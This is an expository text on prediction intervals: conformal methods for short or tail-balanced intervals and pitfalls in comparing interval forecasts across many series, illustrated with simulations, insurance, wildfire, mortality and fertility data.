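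Recalibrating an equal-tailed interval can correct its total coverage but leave its misses more unevenly split between the two tails. In the earlier case, true mean demand is 120 litres but the model assumes 100, and the equal-tailed interval covers 92.8% of weeks, with 1.8% below it and 5.4% above. Given plenty of held-out data, the method extends each end by about 8.5 litres, which brings coverage back to 95%. Misses at the lower end, where the density is high, fall to 0.2%, while those in the long upper tail fall only to 4.8%.

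Other methods aim for the shortest set. The simplest scores each held-out outcome by how low its estimated density was, uses those scores to set a density threshold, and keeps every value whose density is above it. Using one threshold for all cases makes coverage uneven. In the earlier example, coverage would be 97% in calm weeks and 93% in turbulent ones, the combination that minimizes average length. Scoring each outcome by its content c, the probability of the smallest highest-density region that contains it, avoids this unevenness.

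Sesia and Romano's conformal histogram regression (2021) divides the range of outcomes into bins, estimates the probability of each, and looks for the shortest run of bins that contains enough probability. It adapts well to skewness, but Guo, Luo and Zhou (2026), in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals*, object to the computing time its histograms take.

### Moving the centre

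Two methods published in 2026 are designed to find short intervals without estimating a full density or building histograms. The first is CoCP, from *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Su, Zhou and Luo, 2026). It trains one neural network for the centre of each interval and another for the radius.

When the centre moves up slightly, the radius needed to keep the same coverage changes at the rate

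(f(l) − f(u)) / (f(l) + f(u)),

where f(l) and f(u) are the densities at the two ends. For the paint's equal-tailed interval the rate is 0.80. Moving the centre down by one litre therefore lets the radius shrink by 0.8 litres, which makes the interval 1.6 litres shorter. The gain runs out when the two densities are equal, which is the condition for the highest-density interval.

CoCP alternates between two steps. With the centre fixed, it trains the radius so that the interval holds 1 − α of the outcomes, and with the radius fixed, it moves the centre to where the interval would hold more. A hit-or-miss count has no useful gradient for training, so the method smooths the ends of the interval during these steps, then trains the radius once more with sharp ends. It repeats this process on several splits of the training data and averages the results. Finally, it applies the split conformal step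 to the ratio of each held-out error to its radius. If the adjusted quantile of these ratios is 1.1, every radius grows by 10%.

Su and colleagues tested 90% intervals on 20,000 simulated observations whose spread varied with a predictor, over ten random splits of the data. All the methods below covered between 89.7% and 90.3% of outcomes. Their average lengths were:

| Method | Normal errors | Lognormal errors | Exponential errors |
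|---|---|---|---|
| True highest-density interval | 1.59 | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| Split conformal, absolute error | 1.87 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.60 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| Conformal histogram regression | 1.62 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| CoCP | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1.13 |

CoCP's intervals were no shorter than quantile regression's with normal errors, but they were 14% shorter with lognormal errors and 21% shorter with exponential ones. Their coverage at a given value of the predictor was off by 0.7 to 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 for quantile regression. Intervals from CPL, another method in the same test, had an average length of 1.51 on the normal data. They were shorter than the true highest-density intervals because their coverage was uneven, with an average error of 7.6 points at a given value of the predictor.

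CoCP had the shortest intervals on five of the seven real datasets and came second to histogram regression on the other two. For bicycle rentals, its intervals were 23% shorter than those of quantile regression. Su and colleagues' analysis suggests that some of the gain on real data came from averaging several fitted models, in addition to moving the centre. They also tested a version of quantile regression with a tuned, unequal split between the tails. This version came much closer to CoCP on skewed data, but CoCP's intervals were still shorter on nine of the ten simulated and real datasets.

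Because the density is equal at both ends of the highest-density interval, a small shift in the interval's position barely changes its coverage. If an error in the centre shifts the paint forecast's intervals up by one litre, the highest-density interval loses about 0.02 points of coverage, while the equal-tailed interval loses 0.34. But when the forecaster misjudges the spread, the highest-density interval's coverage is more sensitive to the error, as the exponential example with the wrong mean showed.

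The method is slow to train, taking 1,844 seconds on one of the Facebook datasets, compared with 66 for quantile regression, although a faster variant took 463. It also assumes that the outcome's distribution has one peak, and its theory requires the neural networks to approach the true centre and radius as data accumulate, which nobody can guarantee.

### Counting slots between quantiles

Conformal interquantile regression, from Guo and colleagues, estimates many evenly spaced quantiles. The slots between neighbouring quantiles all hold the same probability, so a narrow slot marks a region of high density. For each held-out case, the method starts with the narrowest slot and keeps adding the narrower of the two slots next to the interval until the interval contains the outcome, and the number of slots used is the score.

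With ten slots, the narrowest interval for the paint runs from 41 to 55 litres. If demand is 110 litres, the interval must widen to six slots to include it. If the adjusted quantile of the held-out scores is eight slots, the interval for a new week runs from 0 to 150 litres. The 80% equal-tailed interval for the same forecast is 18 litres longer, running from 27 to 194 litres.

Many held-out cases share the same whole-number score, which makes the intervals slightly too wide. A refined version, CIR+, breaks these ties by the width of the last slot added. Guo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each of three degrees of skewness, with 5,000 observations, 100 slots and a 90% target. Average coverage was between 90.0% and 90.7% throughout, and the average widths were:

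| Skewness | Quantile regression | Histogram regression | Interquantile regression | CIR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 5.95 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 5.72 |
| 1.71 | 5.44 | 4.79 | 5.11 | 4.87 |
| 2.70 | 5.35 | 3.39 | 3.78 | 3.64 |

At the highest skewness, CIR+ intervals were 32% narrower than those from quantile regression. Histogram regression produced even narrower intervals, but took about 120 times as long to calibrate and predict. CIR+ produced the narrowest intervals on some of the seven real datasets, and histogram regression did on the rest.

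Su and colleagues did not include interquantile regression in their main tests, although their paper shares two authors with the paper on that method. Both papers compare their methods with histogram regression, and based on those results, CoCP probably gives shorter intervals and CIR+ takes far less computing. The datasets and settings differed too much to be sure.

### Splitting the misses between the tails

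A forecaster can also keep quantile regression but divide α unequally between the two tails. Wang (2026), in *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, works out how much this shortens the interval. The method calibrates each end separately on the held-out data, giving a share c of the permitted misses to the upper tail and 1 − c to the lower.

The answer depends on how heavy the tails are. Write U(s) for the point with probability s above it. In a heavy tail with index ξ, U(s) grows in proportion to s^(−ξ) as s shrinks, so halving the permitted misses multiplies the upper end by 2^ξ. An upper end with cα above it is therefore about c^(−ξ) times as far out as one with the whole of α above it. If the lower tail has the same index but γ times the scale, it contributes a similar term. As α tends to zero and the samples grow, with ever more held-out outcomes in each tail,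 the length of the interval divided by U(α) approaches

c^(−ξ) + γ(1 − c)^(−ξ).

Setting the slope to zero gives the best split:

c = 1 / (1 + γ^(1/(ξ+1))).

When the tails match (γ = 1), the best split is equal. When the upper tail dominates completely (γ = 0), nearly all of the misses should fall in that tail, and the limiting length is 1. An equal-tailed interval has c = 1/2, so its limiting length in this case is 2^ξ. For ξ = 0.5 that is √2, about 41% longer than necessary.

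The 41% figure is the limit as the level approaches 100%, and the excess can be larger at ordinary levels. For an outcome that exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)², which has ξ = 0.5, the equal-tailed interval is 53% longer than the shortest interval at the 95% level, 46% longer at 99% and 43% longer at 99.9%.

Most of the reduction in length disappears when the lower tail also matters. With ξ = 0.5 and a lower tail that has a quarter of the upper tail's scale, the shortest interval has 72% of its misses above it, and the equal-tailed interval is only 7% longer. With lighter tails, this percentage excess shrinks towards zero as the coverage level rises, as it did for the exponential, though it shrinks slowly for the lognormal.

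Putting every miss on one side can greatly lengthen the interval if the other tail is also heavy. In Wang's simulation of 99% intervals, the lower tail had twice the scale of the upper one. The typical length was 6.2 with equal tails and 6.0 with the best split, but the length rose to 2,840 when the lower tail was given the smallest share of misses that the held-out data allowed.

### Choosing the split from data

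The forecaster doesn't need to know ξ or γ. Under Wang's rule, the forecaster tries a range of splits, computes the average width of the fitted intervals for each, and keeps the split with the smallest average. The coverage guarantee still holds as long as the forecaster chooses the split on data independent of the held-out sample used for calibration, because the rank argument then applies to each end as before. Choosing the split that gives the shortest interval on the calibration errors would undermine the guarantee, for the same reason that the shortest window of posterior draws contains too little probability.

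When the permitted miss rate is split between the two ends of an interval, each end must get at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration outcomes, or it becomes infinite. With 199 calibration outcomes at the 95% level, the lower end must get at least 0.5%, which leaves at most 4.5% for the upper end.

Wang tested the rule on total claims for 24,944 French motor insurance policies and on the final size of 72,685 American wildfires in 2020. Each of 20 random splits used 40% of the data to fit the quantiles, 10% to choose the allocation, 25% to calibrate and 25% to test. At the 95% level the results were:

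| Data | Interval | Coverage | Lower misses | Upper misses | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Equal-tailed | 95.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1 |
| Claims | Chosen split | 95.1% | 0.02% | 4.9% | 0.61 |
| Wildfires | Equal-tailed | 97.7% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1 |
| Wildfires | Chosen split | 95.4% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 0.42 |

The insurance comparison is fair because both intervals covered close to 95% of outcomes. The wildfire comparison makes the chosen split look better than it is, because the equal-tailed intervals covered nearly 98% and some of their extra length went toward that higher coverage. In both cases, the shorter interval misses about twice as many of the largest outcomes, the ones an insurer or a fire service most needs to plan for.

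A single split also has to suit every case. If some products have a heavy upper tail and others an equally heavy lower one, Wang proves that in the limit any common split leaves at least one group with intervals 2^ξ times too long. With equal tails, the worst case is exactly this factor, so they are the safest common choice when the direction of the skew varies.

### A guarantee for each tail

Cuonzo and Deliu (June 2026) want the forecaster to set the two miss rates according to the harm each kind of miss does, and then to guarantee both. They calibrate a lower limit and an upper limit separately, each as a one-sided interval, and report the range between them. Wang's intervals have the same structure. The main difference is that Wang sets the two miss rates according to the interval's length instead of the harm.

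They simulated 3,000 independent outcomes with a long lower tail and repeated this 500 times. The target was 90% coverage with 5% of outcomes missed on each side:

| Method | Lower misses | Upper misses | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, standard | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.29 |
| Absolute error, each tail separately | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.63 |
| Quantile regression, standard | 8.9% | 0.0% | 2.43 |
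| Quantile regression, each tail separately | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.74 |

The standard methods had the right total coverage, but essentially all their misses fell in the long tail, at nearly twice the rate intended for that tail. Correcting this lengthened the intervals by 15% for absolute errors and 13% for quantile regression. With normal outcomes, where there was no imbalance to correct, the correction lengthened the intervals for absolute errors by only 0.5%.

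The test puts quantile regression at a disadvantage because the quantiles came from a model with normal errors. A model that captured the skewness would have given better-placed interval endpoints before recalibration.

Cuonzo and Deliu link the extra length to the gap between the coverage bounds in their theorem, which allows a 90% interval's total coverage to reach about 95%. That gap is wider than necessary, because an outcome can't be both below the lower limit and above the upper one. The two miss rates therefore add, and with continuous scores and n held-out outcomes, total coverage is at most 1 − α + 2/(n + 1). The intervals are longer mainly because they move misses out of the long tail, where each extra percentage point of coverage adds the most length.

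The score has to be able to move each end of the interval inwards as well as outwards. When Cuonzo and Deliu used a version that could only widen intervals, the upper limit in the skewed test stayed far too high, with no observations above it, and the mean length rose from 2.74 to 3.36. Wang's corrections can also only widen intervals, which may partly explain why the coverage of the equal-tailed wildfire intervals was too high.

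For drifting series, they run the adaptive rule separately on each tail, with a working miss rate for each. In simulated series with strong dependence and the same skewed shocks, these absolute-error intervals missed 4.9% of the time on each side and were 18% longer than the standard ones. They also forecast daily returns on three exchange-traded funds, aiming for 10% of returns to fall below the lower limit. Standard conformal intervals and a common volatility model both missed too often on the low side, where the investor loses money. The separately calibrated limits came closest to the target.

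### No shortest interval for every distribution

None of these methods is best for all data. Hong and Nasreddine (2026) prove in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* that, for a fixed sample size, no interval that is valid for every distribution has the shortest mean length.

They prove this by contradiction. Suppose some valid method had the shortest mean length, d, whatever the distribution. An interval between two of the n sorted past outcomes is also valid if it spans enough of them, and its mean length is at most 2(n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations of the outcome, or about 14 for n = 100. If the standard deviation is small enough, this length is less than d, which contradicts the assumption.

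The argument uses the same d for every distribution, but the intervals from any sensible method also get shorter on average when outcomes are less spread out. The argument therefore rules out a single minimum length for all distributions, but does not show whether one method could give the shortest intervals for each distribution separately.

With 39 past outcomes, the range from the smallest to the 37th smallest covers a new continuous outcome with probability 90%, and so does the range from the third smallest to the largest. For an exponential outcome with mean 1, the first range has a mean length of 2.73 and the second 4.17. For its mirror image, with the long tail below, the two lengths swap. A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of the skew can't tell in advance which range will be shorter on average, and choosing the shorter one after seeing the same 39 outcomes would lose the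 guarantee of 90% coverage.

The theorem is consistent with the claims that CoCP and interquantile regression approach the shortest interval, because those claims assume an outcome distribution with one peak, estimates that converge to the truth and a sample that grows without limit.

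## Comparing forecasting models in practice

The paint merchant may stock hundreds of products, and a health agency may forecast admissions to hundreds of hospitals. To rank models across so many series, an evaluator has to reduce thousands of intervals to a few numbers, and which model ranks first can depend on how the results are averaged.

### Measures for many series

Coverage is the easiest criterion to combine because it has no units. For a set of forecasts, the absolute coverage error is

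|share of outcomes inside their intervals − (1 − α)|.

The absolute difference between empirical and nominal coverage can be used to judge both highest-density and equal-tailed intervals. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (Shang and Jiménez-Varón, 2026) calculates it for death rates in Japan's 47 prefectures, separately for each prefecture, sex and forecast horizon. In each case, the paper averages coverage over 96 age groups before taking the absolute difference, so intervals that are too wide for children and too narrow for the elderly can still give an error near zero. Taking the absolute difference for each age first would reveal this fault, but the test period is only ten years long. With ten independent outcomes, even perfectly calibrated 95% intervals have an average absolute error of about 6 percentage points.

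Width does have units, so a plain average over many products mostly reflects the products with the largest sales. Evaluators usually divide each series' widths by a scale taken from its own past. A common choice is the average absolute change over m periods,

s = (1/(T − m)) · Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|,

where T is the number of past observations and the sum runs from t = m + 1 to T. For monthly data with a yearly pattern m is 12, and without a seasonal pattern it is 1. If the paint's weekly demands are independent, s is 75 litres in a long record. The scaled width is then 3.55 for the equal-tailed interval and 3.15 for the highest-density interval. Mean width favours highest-density intervals by construction, so it is a fair measure only between intervals of the same kind with similar coverage.

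The M4 competition, a 2018 contest on 100,000 series, scaled the interval score in the same way. If IS is the interval score for one outcome and H is the number of steps forecast, the mean scaled interval score is

MSIS = (1/H) · Σ IS / s.

The M4 forecasting competition used the mean scaled interval score to evaluate 95% prediction intervals. Like the interval score, it assumes equal tails. In the paint example, its expected value is 4.4 for the equal-tailed interval and 4.7 for the highest-density interval, where lower is better.

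The COVID-19 forecast hubs, which collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams, used the weighted interval score. It combines the forecast median with K intervals at different levels:

WIS = [½ · |y − median| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ] / (K + ½).

The weight α/2 cancels the interval score's factor of 2/α, so the penalty for each death by which the outcome misses an interval is the same at every level. The weighted score equals twice the average quantile penalty over the median and the 2K interval ends, and with many well-spread levels it approximates the CRPS. It assumes that the intervals are equal-tailed at every level. It is also measured in the units of the outcome, so populous regions dominate an unweighted average across regions.

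### Coverage errors that cancel

In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google released in August 2026. Google trained it on a large collection of time series so that it could forecast new ones without further training. To be sure that the model had not seen the test data, they simulated 7,200 series from nine processes at four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations. This gave 36 scenarios of 200 series each. TimesFM-3 and five classical methods then forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 supplies only the 10th to 90th percentiles, so its widest interval is the 80% equal-tailed one.

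The table compares it with two of the classical methods. AutoARIMA selects a model that forecasts from past values and past errors, and AutoETS selects a form of exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight. The table reports scaled 80% interval scores, each averaged over the four lengths.

| Process | TimesFM-3: coverage | AutoARIMA: coverage | AutoETS: coverage | TimesFM-3: score | AutoARIMA: score | AutoETS: score |
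|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 81.7% | 77.7% | 85.2% | 6.05 | 6.36 | 7.67 |
| Autoregression with moving average | 81.7% | 76.6% | 87.4% | 6.86 | 6.98 | 9.09 |
| ARIMA with drift | 70.4% | 70.6% | 61.8% | 21.24 | 22.03 | 22.12 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 5.69 | 5.65 | 11.04 |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 81.8% | 72.4% | 68.6% | 3.98 | 4.29 | 6.51 |
| Level with a sudden jump | 85.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 4.55 | 7.53 | 7.21 |
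| Growth towards a ceiling | 84.5% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 4.55 | 5.17 | 5.91 |
| Intermittent demand | 81.8% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 3.54 | 4.40 | 4.50 |
| Autoregression, changing volatility | 80.7% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 5.67 | 5.82 | 7.07 |
| Average | 81.4% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 6.90 | 7.58 | 9.01 |

AutoARIMA's average coverage is the closest of these three models to the nominal 80%, at 0.6 points away, and TimesFM-3's is the furthest, at 1.4 points. But AutoARIMA's intervals covered too few outcomes on six of the nine processes. Its average is close to 80% largely because of the process with a sudden jump, which inflated its variance estimate and made its intervals very wide. Without that process, its average coverage would be 77.0%.

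Averaging the absolute errors of the 36 scenarios reverses the order. The average is 4.7 points for TimesFM-3, 6.6 for AutoARIMA and 10.1 for AutoETS. Chance explains only part of the 4.7 points, because even a perfect forecaster would average between 0.7 and 2.3 points in this design, depending on how strongly the 12 hits or misses in one series are correlated. TimesFM-3's coverage in single scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%, and Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that no method gave reliable 80% intervals on all nine processes.

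### Wins, averages and benchmarks

TimesFM-3 had the lowest interval score of the six methods in 22 of the 36 scenarios. Its advantage was largest after the sudden jump, where its intervals were about half as wide as the classical ones and still covered 83–89% of outcomes.

A count of wins gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one, and it depends on which other methods are included. For point forecasts, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 scenarios when the researchers compared six methods, but in none when they compared fifteen. One of the added methods was TimesFM-3 with slightly different settings, which had the lowest error in five scenarios.

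Averages of scaled scores have a different weakness because the hardest series dominate them. For example, the ARIMA process with drift contributes about a third of TimesFM-3's total score. Dividing each method's score by the best score on the same process gives every process equal weight. TimesFM-3's worst result is then 1.24 times the best score, compared with 1.65 for AutoARIMA and 2.41 for AutoETS.

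The scale s can also be unreliable. For seasonal series of 24 months, it is calculated from only 12 differences, and in one of the seasonal processes it varied by about a third from series to series. For slow-selling products it can be zero, which makes the scaled score undefined. In one analysis, Ebrahim and colleagues left out 15 of 4,000 simulated demand series for this reason.

The choice of benchmark matters most to someone like the paint merchant. On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had an average quantile penalty about 15% lower than the classical methods, whose normal intervals assigned probability to negative demand. But the deciles of each product's past demand scored slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. The simulated demand was independent from one period to the next, which suits a method that only sorts past sales. Even so, without that benchmark, the comparison would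 have credited TimesFM-3 with an advantage that sorting past sales also provides.

On real data, coverage and scores can rank methods in opposite orders. For the final 18 months of 1,000 monthly M4 series, the 80% intervals of the seasonal naive method, which repeats last year's values, covered 78.0% of outcomes, and those of TimesFM-3 covered 76.1%. The naive method's coverage was closer to 80%, but its scaled interval score was worse, at 6.56 against 4.54 for TimesFM-3. Its forecasts were poor, which made its intervals wide enough to cover nearly the right share of outcomes.

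### Fertility forecasts for 144 populations

Coverage that is right on average can also conceal misses on the wrong side. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, forecast the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life. Their three leading models were:

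- NeuralTFR, a small neural network trained on the combined histories of 230 countries and territories
- a spline regression, which fits connected straight lines to the same histories
- BayesTFR, the Bayesian model behind the United Nations projections.

Each model forecast the 15 years after 1995, 2000 and 2006 for the same 144 populations, with 80% and 95% intervals.

NeuralTFR, BayesTFR and the spline all had overall coverage close to the nominal levels, but coverage varied widely between populations. NeuralTFR's 95% intervals contained every observation in 57% of populations and fewer than 80% of observations in 6% of them. Outcomes outside the intervals were more often above than below for NeuralTFR and the spline, and more often below for BayesTFR.

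BayesTFR's misses were concentrated in populations that started with between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, where it forecast too much recovery. In this group, 19.6% of outcomes fell below its 80% intervals, compared with the 10% expected for equal-tailed intervals. Its coverage also fell as the horizon lengthened, to about 63% in years 11 to 15. Its intervals for these populations were narrower than those of the other two models but had worse interval scores, so ranking by width alone would have put the intervals with the worst scores first.

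In populations that started below 1.5, NeuralTFR's intervals covered 80.0% of outcomes in years 11 to 15, and the spline's intervals, which were similar in width, covered 79.6%. The spline's coverage was 61.8% until the researchers smoothed its coefficients across forecast years.

Ciganda and colleagues compared interval scores within each population. The table gives BayesTFR's score minus NeuralTFR's, in births per woman, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive values favour NeuralTFR.

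| Starting fertility | 80% intervals | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All populations | 0.057 (0.025 to 0.092) | 0.071 (0.036 to 0.112) |
| Below 1.5 | 0.029 (−0.020 to 0.100) | 0.022 (−0.010 to 0.050) |
| 1.5 to 2.1 | 0.058 (−0.015 to 0.139) | −0.033 (−0.076 to 0.052) |
| 2.1 or above | 0.096 (0.050 to 0.139) | 0.160 (0.109 to 0.201) |

The overall advantage is 6–7% of BayesTFR's median score. The advantage is clear only in the high-fertility group, although BayesTFR's coverage was worst in the middle-fertility group. Someone choosing a model for Europe or East Asia would learn little about its intervals from the overall ranking.

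Whether NeuralTFR or the spline does better depends on how the scores are summarized. For 95% intervals in populations with a total fertility rate below 1.5, NeuralTFR scored better in 80% of cases, but the spline had the better mean score because NeuralTFR missed badly a few times in Hong Kong and Macao.

The confidence intervals in the table are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if populations were independent, but neighbouring countries share many influences, and some of the forecast periods overlap. Ciganda and colleagues therefore give more weight to the size of a difference and to whether it has the same sign for all three starting years.

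### Testing a difference in scores

When two models forecast the same outcomes, the evaluator should subtract their scores outcome by outcome, because an unusual week tends to raise both. The most common test of these paired differences is one that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. If d̄ is the average of N differences, the statistic is

DM = √N · d̄ / ŝ.

Here ŝ² is an estimate of the long-run variance, which allows for correlation between nearby differences. A standard version is

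ŝ² = γ₀ + 2 · Σ (1 − k/(L + 1)) · γₖ,

where γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart and the sum runs from k = 1 to L. Forecasts made h steps ahead overlap, so L should be at least h − 1. If the models are equally good and the record is long, the statistic lies outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

The average interval score can be hard to estimate because it depends heavily on a few large misses. In the earlier exponential example, the expected score of the 95% equal-tailed interval is 0.32 better than that of the highest-density interval. Yet the highest-density interval scores better on about 95% of forecasts, because it is shorter and scores worse only when the outcome exceeds its upper end. After 200 forecasts, it still has the better average about 18% of the time. An evaluator would need about 1,800 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

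In this example, selecting an interval by number of wins or median score would favor the one with the worse expected score. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test would lead to the same choice because it replaces the score differences with their ranks, which don't reflect how large the largest differences are. A consistent score guarantees only that honest forecasts have the lowest mean score.

Both studies above used the Wilcoxon test, but they first averaged each series' scores over the forecast horizon, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the 57% of populations where NeuralTFR's 95% intervals contained every observation, its score was the average width of those intervals. Ebrahim and colleagues found a similar conflict with point forecasts of intermittent demand. A paired t-test, which compares means, showed TimesFM-3 to be better than the naive method at every length, while the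 Wilcoxon test showed no difference, because TimesFM-3 was slightly worse on about two-thirds of the series and much better on a few.

### Few misses favour the narrower interval

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, explains why intervals are hard to compare at high levels. When an outcome falls inside both intervals, their scores differ only by the difference in width, which the evaluator already knew. New information comes only from outcomes that miss at least one interval, so the number of misses acts as the sample size. A comparison of 99% intervals over 10,000 forecasts therefore depends on little more than a hundred outcomes. Coelho proves that for some pairs of forecasts, any test needs a number of forecasts that grows in proportion to 1/α, but the number of misses it needs does not grow.

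The Diebold–Mariano test is biased towards the narrower interval when few outcomes fall outside the intervals. If none has yet done so, every score difference favours the narrower interval, and the differences vary only as much as the widths do. The estimated variance is then small and the test statistic very large, even if the narrower interval is worse.

Coelho measured this bias in simulations where a narrow and a wide interval had equal expected scores. A two-sided 5% test should then favour each of them 2.5% of the time. With 250 forecasts, the results were:

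| Nominal level | Outcomes | Expected misses of the narrower interval | Test favours narrower | Test favours wider | Bootstrap-t favours narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normal | 69 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 95% | Normal | 24 | 6.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 99% | Normal | 7 | 12.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 80% | Heavy-tailed | 64 | 4.1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 95% | Heavy-tailed | 18 | 7.3% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
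| 99% | Heavy-tailed | 4 | 18.6% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

The test wrongly favoured the narrower interval more than twice as often as intended in every setting with fewer than 25 expected misses, and in some settings with up to 63 when outcomes were heavy-tailed. Two standard small-sample corrections changed the error rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they adjust the variance estimate and the problem comes from skewness in the differences. Most differences are small and favour the narrower interval, while a few are large and favour the wider one.

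The last column shows a better remedy, the bootstrap-t test. It resamples the differences many times, recalculates the statistic each time, and takes its critical values from the results, so it accounts for the skewness. If the differences depend on each other, the evaluator should resample them in blocks. Coelho also offers a stricter method that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results, but it needs two to three times as many forecasts to reach the same power.

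The bias also appears in real data. Coelho compared six models of the worst daily losses on seven stock indices, in pairs and in separate 250-day windows, using forecasts of the 2.5% quantile and of the average loss beyond it. In a typical window, the return fell below at least one of the two models' quantile forecasts on nine days. Among significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on all the other days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one. Resampling whole calendar years gives a gap between these rates of 2 to 20 percentage points, a range that is wide but entirely above zero.

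The same bias favours highest-density intervals, which are never longer than equal-tailed intervals from the same forecast. In the exponential example, there is a 7% chance that no outcome in a year of weekly forecasts falls above the highest-density interval's upper end. That interval would then be significantly better according to the test, although its expected score is worse.

### When models report different kinds of interval

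If one team publishes highest-density intervals and another publishes equal-tailed ones, differences in length, coverage and score reflect both the models and the choice of interval. The evaluator can separate the two by going back to the predictive distributions:

1. **Fix the terms in advance.** Choose the outcomes, horizons, nominal level and scale (litres or log litres, for example) before anyone sees the results, and give both models the same past data.
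2. **Collect posterior draws from each model.** Take the same number from each, and enough to make Monte Carlo error small compared with the differences of interest.
3. **Compute both kinds of interval from each set of draws,** with the same code.
4. **Compare like with like.** Use the interval score for the equal-tailed pair. For the highest-density pair, which has no general score, check coverage first and then compare lengths.
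5. **Report lower and upper misses** beside the numbers that each model's own forecasts imply, separately for each horizon and important group.
6. **Rank the models by a score for the whole distribution,** such as the CRPS or log score, and test the mean of the paired differences.

In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) predict a treatment's effect in a new study from the results of earlier ones. They compute both equal-tailed and highest-density intervals from the same simulated effects, and recommend at least 100,000 draws.

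The exponential example shows what the procedure changes. There, the highest-density interval from the correct model (A) scored slightly worse than the equal-tailed interval from a model that put the mean at 0.81 (B). Computing both kinds of 95% interval for both models gives:

| | Model A (correct) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed: length | 3.66 | 2.97 |
| Equal-tailed: lower and upper misses | 2.5% and 2.5% | 2.0% and 5.0% |
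| Equal-tailed: expected interval score | 4.68 | 4.99 |
| Highest-density: length | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| Highest-density: upper misses | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Expected CRPS | 0.500 | 0.510 |

Model B's intervals are shorter only because they miss too many outcomes, particularly above the upper limit. Model A now has the better interval score and the better CRPS.

Scoring the whole distribution also takes less data, because every outcome adds information, not only the misses. To have an 80% chance of detecting that A is better, the evaluator would need about 1,900 forecasts with the 95% interval score, 860 with the CRPS and 760 with the log score. But the CRPS gives little weight to the far tails, so a merchant whose main worry is running out of stock should also compare the models' penalties for the upper quantile that sets the stock level. This comparison needs a longer record.

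If a team can't supply draws but can supply quantiles, the evaluator can compare those with the same quantiles from the other model. If the team has published only a highest-density interval, the evaluator can't recover the quantiles from its endpoints. The evaluator can then only compute the other model's highest-density interval at the same level and compare the two intervals' coverage, length and misses on each side.
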